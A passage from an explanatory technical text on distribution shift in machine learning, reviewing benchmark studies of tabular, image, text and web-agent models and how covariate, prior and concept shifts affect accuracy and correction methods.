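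Each part suggests a different repair. If familiar but difficult inputs have become more common, reweighting the old data may be enough. If the loss is on inputs that training rarely covered, the developer needs more data of that kind. If $P(Y\mid X)$ has changed, the developer needs new labels or new features.

### What moved in the census and traffic records

The table lists seven settings that Liu and colleagues examined closely. The last column shows how well a model's accuracy on the old data predicted its accuracy on the new data, across 22 methods with 200 configurations each. A value of 1 would mean a perfectly linear relationship between the two accuracies.

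| Prediction | Change | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to $P(Y\mid X)$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride of at least 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
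| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income of at least $50,000 | Younger to older Californians, by resampling | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues report that changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ accounted for over half of the loss in 87.2% of all the pairs that lost more than 8 points, and for over 60% of it in 70.2% of them. Their introduction gives the first figure as 80%, which is still a large majority. They also give 169 both as the number of possible pairs and as the number with large losses. No whole number out of 169 comes to 87.2%, but 41 out of 47 does, and 33 out of 47 comes to 70.2%, so the percentages probably describe far fewer than 169 pairs.

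The sixth row is especially important for environmental datashift because it is the only setting in which the same place changed over the years. Most of the other comparisons train a model in one place and test it in another at the same time. In the sixth row, the model lost accuracy mainly because the inputs shifted, and Liu and colleagues found prominent input shifts nowhere else in their natural data. One prediction task in one state is too little evidence to establish a rule about change over time, but it does mean that the headline figure describes differences between places.

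### Missing features

Liu and colleagues suspect that $P(Y\mid X)$ changes so often in tables because the tables leave out variables that matter. They tested this on the move from California to Puerto Rico. They looked for the kinds of people whose predicted income differed most between the two datasets, and found mainly college-educated workers in fields such as management, business and education. Those jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish. The researchers then added each person's English proficiency from the census database.

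The loss of accuracy fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. Covariate shift described the move poorly with the original nine features, but fairly well once one more was added. This reverses the earlier example, in which dropping age from the inputs turned a covariate shift into a change in the posterior.

Adding English proficiency did not significantly improve the same Californian models when they were applied to South Dakota. A developer therefore cannot rely on one well-chosen column to work everywhere. Liu and colleagues also added 250 labelled records from Puerto Rico to the training data, which helped more when the records came from the group with the largest change than when they were chosen at random.

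### Class shares in the same kind of data

A change in $P(Y\mid X)$ is evidence against covariate shift but not against prior shift, which also changes $P(Y\mid X)$. When only the prevalence in the screening example changes, from 50% to 5%, the split above attributes a 16.4-point rise in the error rate to the change in $P(Y\mid X)$ and falls of 1.3 and 10.6 points to changes in the inputs. A pure prior shift would therefore appear in Liu and colleagues' results as a large change in $P(Y\mid X)$. Cai and colleagues point out that the same method can condition on the label instead of the input. The middle term is then zero for the screening test, because the test's error rates among the sick and the healthy don't change.

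*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) gives some evidence about class shares. TableShift has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with a group of people or institutions held back for testing. The losses below are for a well-tuned model built from decision trees.

| Prediction | Group held back by | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
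| Whether a student's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Estimated risk level | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Insurance type | 6.3 |
| Readmission of diabetic patients within 30 days | Source of admission | 5.9 |
| Voting in a presidential election | Region | 2.6 |
| Income of at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

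Models lost more accuracy when the class shares differed more between the old and new data. Accuracy on the old data and the change in class shares together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on the new data.

This correlation is weaker support for prior shift than it appears. Gardner and colleagues call any change in $P(Y)$ label shift, whether or not $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed, and they expect almost every real shift to mix changes in the class shares, the inputs and the posterior. Some of the change in $P(Y)$ also comes from how they split the data. Splitting by estimated credit risk, for example, is almost certain to produce groups with different repayment rates.

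The two studies seem to disagree about whether the best model on old data is also the best on new data, but they made different comparisons. Gardner and colleagues found a clear linear relation between accuracy on old and new data (correlation 0.81) after pooling 15 tasks. Easy tasks tend to remain easier than hard ones after a shift, which alone would produce some correlation. Liu and colleagues compared models on one task at a time, as a developer has to, and found a weak relation whenever a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ caused most of the loss in performance.

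In these studies, training methods designed for robustness gave little reliable protection. In TableShift, no method consistently beat the ordinary ones. Methods that guard against a worst case reduced the loss of accuracy under shift, but they were less accurate on the old data. Methods meant for changing class shares did not remove the link between those shares and the loss of accuracy. None of these methods used deployment inputs, so the experiment did not test the Bayes correction, which estimates the new prior from them. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of decision trees were competitive in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy under shift as other models. Worst-case methods did well in three settings and poorly in the others. They improved noticeably when the researchers tuned them using labelled data from the new place.

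### Tabular foundation models

Since 2023, developers have begun to use foundation models for tables. Such a model is trained once on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. Given a new table, it uses the labelled rows as examples and predicts the remaining labels without further training. This makes it quick to apply, but the labelled rows still come from $P$. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, the model learns the old one from these rows.

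In *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), Cheng, Jia and colleagues tested TabPFN v2, one of the best-known of these models, on shifts that included those in TableShift and Liu and colleagues' benchmark. The model lost much of its performance when $P(Y\mid X)$ changed. They recommend it for small data sets with balanced classes when only the inputs have shifted, and recommend decision-tree models for general use.

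The paper is more positive about TabPFN v2's ability to notice new classes, but its figures hardly justify this. The test left one class out of training and used the AUC to measure how well each model's outputs separated that class from the known ones. TabPFN v2 scored 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 and 0.67 on four data sets, where chance is 0.50. A simple neural network did better on two of them.

Newer models still have this problem. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine such models on three TableShift tasks, although two of the models needed too much memory to run on the voting data. The AUC generally fell under shift, by between 0.003 and 0.060. The largest losses came when models that predict lead poisoning in children were applied to households at a different level of poverty. Models pre-trained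 on real tables scored higher before and after the shift, but their losses were no smaller.

Loza and colleagues conclude that a change in class shares is the most important kind of shift for these models. Their own ranking does not support this, since performance fell less on the loan task, which they chose to represent such a change, than on the poverty task. The AUC is also a poor measure of the effect of a change in class shares. It is the probability that a random member of one class receives a higher score than a random member of the other, so it depends only on the distribution of inputs within each class and would not change under pure prior shift. A real fall in AUC on the loan task would therefore show that $P(X\mid Y)$ had moved and that the prior shift assumption was false. The evidence for such a fall is weak, because the unshifted test set had only 278 borrowers. At an AUC near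 0.72, the sampling error from that set alone gives a standard error of about 0.03.

### Hospital cases

When a model's accuracy falls after deployment, there is rarely enough information to tell which assumption failed. Hundreds of American hospitals have used a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and others, cited by Cai and colleagues, found that it performed substantially worse in use than the vendor had claimed. The patients, the way hospitals record symptoms, or the relation between the two could have differed from the training data. Comparing overall performance does not distinguish between these explanations.

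More is known about tissue images from WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmarks that tests models on real changes of hospital, region or period. In one task, a model has to detect tumours in images from a hospital that supplied no training data. According to *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which uses this task, the hospitals have different scanners and stain their samples differently, so the colours and textures vary. Tumours therefore look different at the new hospital, so the prior shift assumption fails. Covariate shift is more plausible, since the same image should receive the same diagnosis anywhere. However, if colour alone is enough to identify the hospital, overlap is poor and importance weights will be of little use. The chest X-ray model from the first section, which did worse at other hospital networks, may have had the same problem.

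Even a change in how common a disease is, the standard example of prior shift, can break the assumption that $P(X\mid Y)$ stays fixed. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the COVID-19 epidemic. As the share of positive tests changed, so did treatment, the ages of the people infected and the virus itself. Infected patients in one phase could therefore differ systematically from those in another. A developer could have learned this from medical knowledge about the epidemic, without any new labels for the model.

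### Estimating class shares when prior shift is false

If the assumptions are usually false to some degree, it matters how badly the corrections then fail. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, measured this for estimates of the class prior. They used Amazon reviews of books and electronics, labelled positive or negative by star rating. They trained each method on 5,000 reviews and then used it to estimate the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. They controlled the sampling, so they could choose exactly what changed between the training reviews and the samples.

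The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the six methods. The uncorrected count is the share of reviews that the classifier labels positive. The average probability is the mean of the classifier's scores, which is the right estimate under covariate shift. The adjusted count and EM both assume prior shift. In every row but the first, half of the training reviews were positive.

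| What changed | Uncorrected count | Average probability | Adjusted count | EM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive share changes by 50 points | 16.6 | 16.2 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Book share rises by 50 points, positive share stays at 50% | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Electronics only to books only, positive share stays at 50% | 10.7 | 6.5 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| Book share rises by 50 points, positive share falls to 25% | 7.0 | 10.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
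| Electronics only to books only, positive share falls to 25% | 2.9 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| Electronics only to books only, positive share rises to 75% | 23.1 | 21.3 | 22.5 | 23.6 |

Under prior shift, EM was far better than the simple counts. It also still worked under a moderate change of products. But when the classifier had not been trained on any book reviews, EM was the worst of the four methods. On average, it estimated a change of 20 points in the share of positive reviews when the share had not changed.

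The average probability did best when only the products changed, as theory predicts, and did badly whenever the positive share also changed. González and colleagues call the last three rows mixed covariate shift and treat the posterior as fixed. But they changed the positive share by drawing more or fewer positive reviews within each product category, which changes the posterior by Bayes' rule. This is closer to sparse joint shift, with the product category as the shifted feature. The good results of EM and the adjusted count in the fourth row are therefore unsurprising, since both categories there were already in the training data.

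Another experiment changed only the number of positive book reviews, which altered the distribution of inputs among positive reviews but not among negative ones. The methods that correct for prior shift became less accurate, while the uncorrected ones improved by accident. When positive book reviews became rare, most of the remaining positive reviews were about electronics, and the classifier missed more of these. The missed reviews offset its tendency to overestimate the share of positive reviews when that share had fallen.

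In the final experiment, the meaning of "positive" differed between the training and test data. For example, the training data might count any review above one star as positive, while the test data counts only five-star reviews. Each star rating was equally common, so the true positive share fell from 80% to 20% even though the reviews stayed the same. An estimator that worked perfectly under the old definition would still estimate 80%. All six methods became less accurate as the definitions diverged, and no method could have avoided this without new labels.

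### When class shares and class appearance change together

RLSbench covers a wider range of data and tests the accuracy of both the predictions and the estimated class shares. It has 14 data sets of images, text and tables, several of them from WILDS. Each has at least two versions of the same task, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects, so $P(X\mid Y)$ differs between training and deployment. The experimenters resampled the deployment data to change the class shares by varying amounts. They trained more than 30,000 models on the resulting 560 pairs of training and deployment data.

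RLSbench tested 13 popular methods that adapt a model to unlabelled deployment inputs, for instance by matching features or by training the model on its own predictions. When the class shares stayed the same, these methods often beat a model trained only on the old data. Under the most severe changes in class shares, all but one of them did worse than that model. Earlier theory had predicted such failures for methods that match features, and RLSbench found them in the other families of methods too.

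Two simple corrections repaired most of the damage:

1. During training, balance the classes in the old data, and balance the new data according to the model's current guesses about its labels.
2. Afterwards, estimate the new class shares with a method for prior shift and apply the Bayes correction to the model's outputs.

Together, the corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class shares changed a lot, and they changed it by less than half a point when the shares stayed the same. Existing methods with these corrections also did better than methods designed specifically for this combination of shifts. No method was best throughout, but for text the best choice overall was the unadapted model with only the Bayes correction.

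The second correction succeeds even though the benchmark is designed to violate one of its assumptions, and the screening test may explain why. When the test's false-positive rate rose from 20% to 30% and the true prevalence was 5%, the adjusted count gave 19%, which is a poor estimate but much closer than the old prevalence of 50%. If the prevalence had stayed at 50%, the same rise in false positives would have produced an estimate of 57%, which is worse than keeping the old figure. A correction based on a slightly false assumption therefore helps when the class prior has changed a lot and can do harm when it has not. Garg and colleagues found the same pattern for some methods, where the Bayes correction slightly reduced accuracy under small changes and clearly raised it under large ones.

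They also measured the value of deployment labels for deciding when to stop training. Compared with using only old data, these labels changed accuracy by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables. On tables, the change was about as large as the largest gains from the two corrections.

### What artificial and natural shifts can show

An experimenter who creates a shift knows which distribution moved and by how much, and can therefore check that a method works when its assumption holds and measure how fast it gets worse as the assumption fails. Such experiments cannot show how often the assumption holds or fails in practice. González and colleagues note that critics have called the usual range of artificial class shares implausible. Researchers can instead use dated records in which the shares really did vary, but suitable data sets are rare, contain few separate periods and sometimes show little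 change.

Natural shifts have realistic sizes and combinations, but analysts have to work out afterwards what changed. Their answer depends on which features the data contain and which inputs they compare, as the examples of English proficiency and the choice of shared distribution showed. Because Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which a good model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, and Liu and colleagues counted pairs with large losses, neither study estimates how often a deployed model will meet a given kind of shift.

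RLSbench lies between the two. Most of its differences in $P(X\mid Y)$ come from real collections of data, but its class shares are drawn at random, independently of those differences. In an epidemic, the class shares and $P(X\mid Y)$ can change for the same reason. If testing expands as a disease spreads, for example, doctors will find more cases and also milder ones. A method that does well when the changes are independent could still fail when they are linked.

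### Outputs that are texts or actions

The equation $P(X,Y)=P(Y)P(X\mid Y)$ still holds when $Y$ is a paragraph written by a language model, but $P(Y)$ is no longer a short list of numbers. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 fragments. If each text is its own class, almost every text in deployment would be a class that never occurred in training, and a confusion matrix would need a row for every possible text.

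The usual solution is to replace the text with something simpler, such as whether an answer is correct. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) does this for panels of consumers simulated by language models. It treats each consumer's characteristics as $X$ and the response as a number $Y$, and applies Cai and colleagues' split to the average response. One part comes from having the wrong mix of consumers on the panel, which weights can correct. The other comes from consumers with the same characteristics responding differently, and a company would have to calibrate the predicted responses or give up on the panel to deal with it. The analysis applies only to the number, and two populations with the same average response could still give very different reasons for it.

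Liu and colleagues expect changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ to be less common for images and text than for tables, because a picture or a passage usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. But many questions to a language model leave out information needed to answer them. The correct answer to "Who is the prime minister?" can change after an election, and the question doesn't include the date. If the model receives the date and recent news as part of its input, the inputs change instead of $P(Y\mid X)$.

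Actions need a larger change to the mathematics. Chen, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SkillShift-Bench*, study web agents, which are language models that operate websites. Such agents can save procedures that worked, called skills, and reuse them later. The benchmark has 355 tasks on three systems, for managing software projects, online shops and web pages. It changes the website while keeping the goal, the relevant items, the necessary functions and the test of success the same. Three kinds of change affect different stages of using a skill:

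- A new version or theme of the site moves menus and pages, so a skill may no longer suit the place where the agent starts it.
- Changes to the layout and the underlying code make it harder to find the right button.
- Pop-up windows block an action that would otherwise have worked.

After these changes, agents completed fewer tasks and took more steps, and more of their skills failed. The pop-ups caused the most trouble. The layout change resembles a class-conditional shift, since the same button now looks different. The pop-ups are more like concept shift, because an action that was right for a page no longer works there. But these comparisons hold only for the first step, because an agent's actions determine which pages it sees next. One wrong click changes the distribution of all later inputs, even if the website then stays the same. Small losses in reliability per step also accumulate.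 If a task takes 20 steps and the agent cannot recover from a mistake, a fall in reliability from 99% to 95% reduces the success rate from 82% to 36%.

Chen and colleagues therefore describe the environment with rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to another. For a series of $K$ tasks with at most $H$ steps each, they measure the total change as

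$$V_K=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(\Delta_r^{(k)}+H\,\Delta_p^{(k)}\big),$$

where $\Delta_r^{(k)}$ and $\Delta_p^{(k)}$ are the largest changes in any reward and in any set of transition probabilities between one task and the next. They prove that an idealised agent, which starts from its saved skills and learns from a sliding window of recent tasks, loses at most about $K^{2/3}(V_K+1)^{1/3}$ in total compared with the best policy for each task. The best policy here is one that also pays a penalty for departing from the saved skills.

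Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound per task over 1,000 tasks is 0.1 if the site never changes and 0.2 if the total change is 7. If the site keeps changing at a constant rate, the bound does not fall as the agent completes more tasks. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and a window chosen with knowledge of $V_K$, so it does not cover a real browser.

The practical method keeps the saved skills as they are. Before each action, it checks which candidate actions are possible on the current page and ranks them accordingly, which improved the agents' performance after a change. An agent can often see at once that a click has had no effect. A screening test has no equivalent check, because no one can tell from a patient's result that the old interpretation has stopped working.
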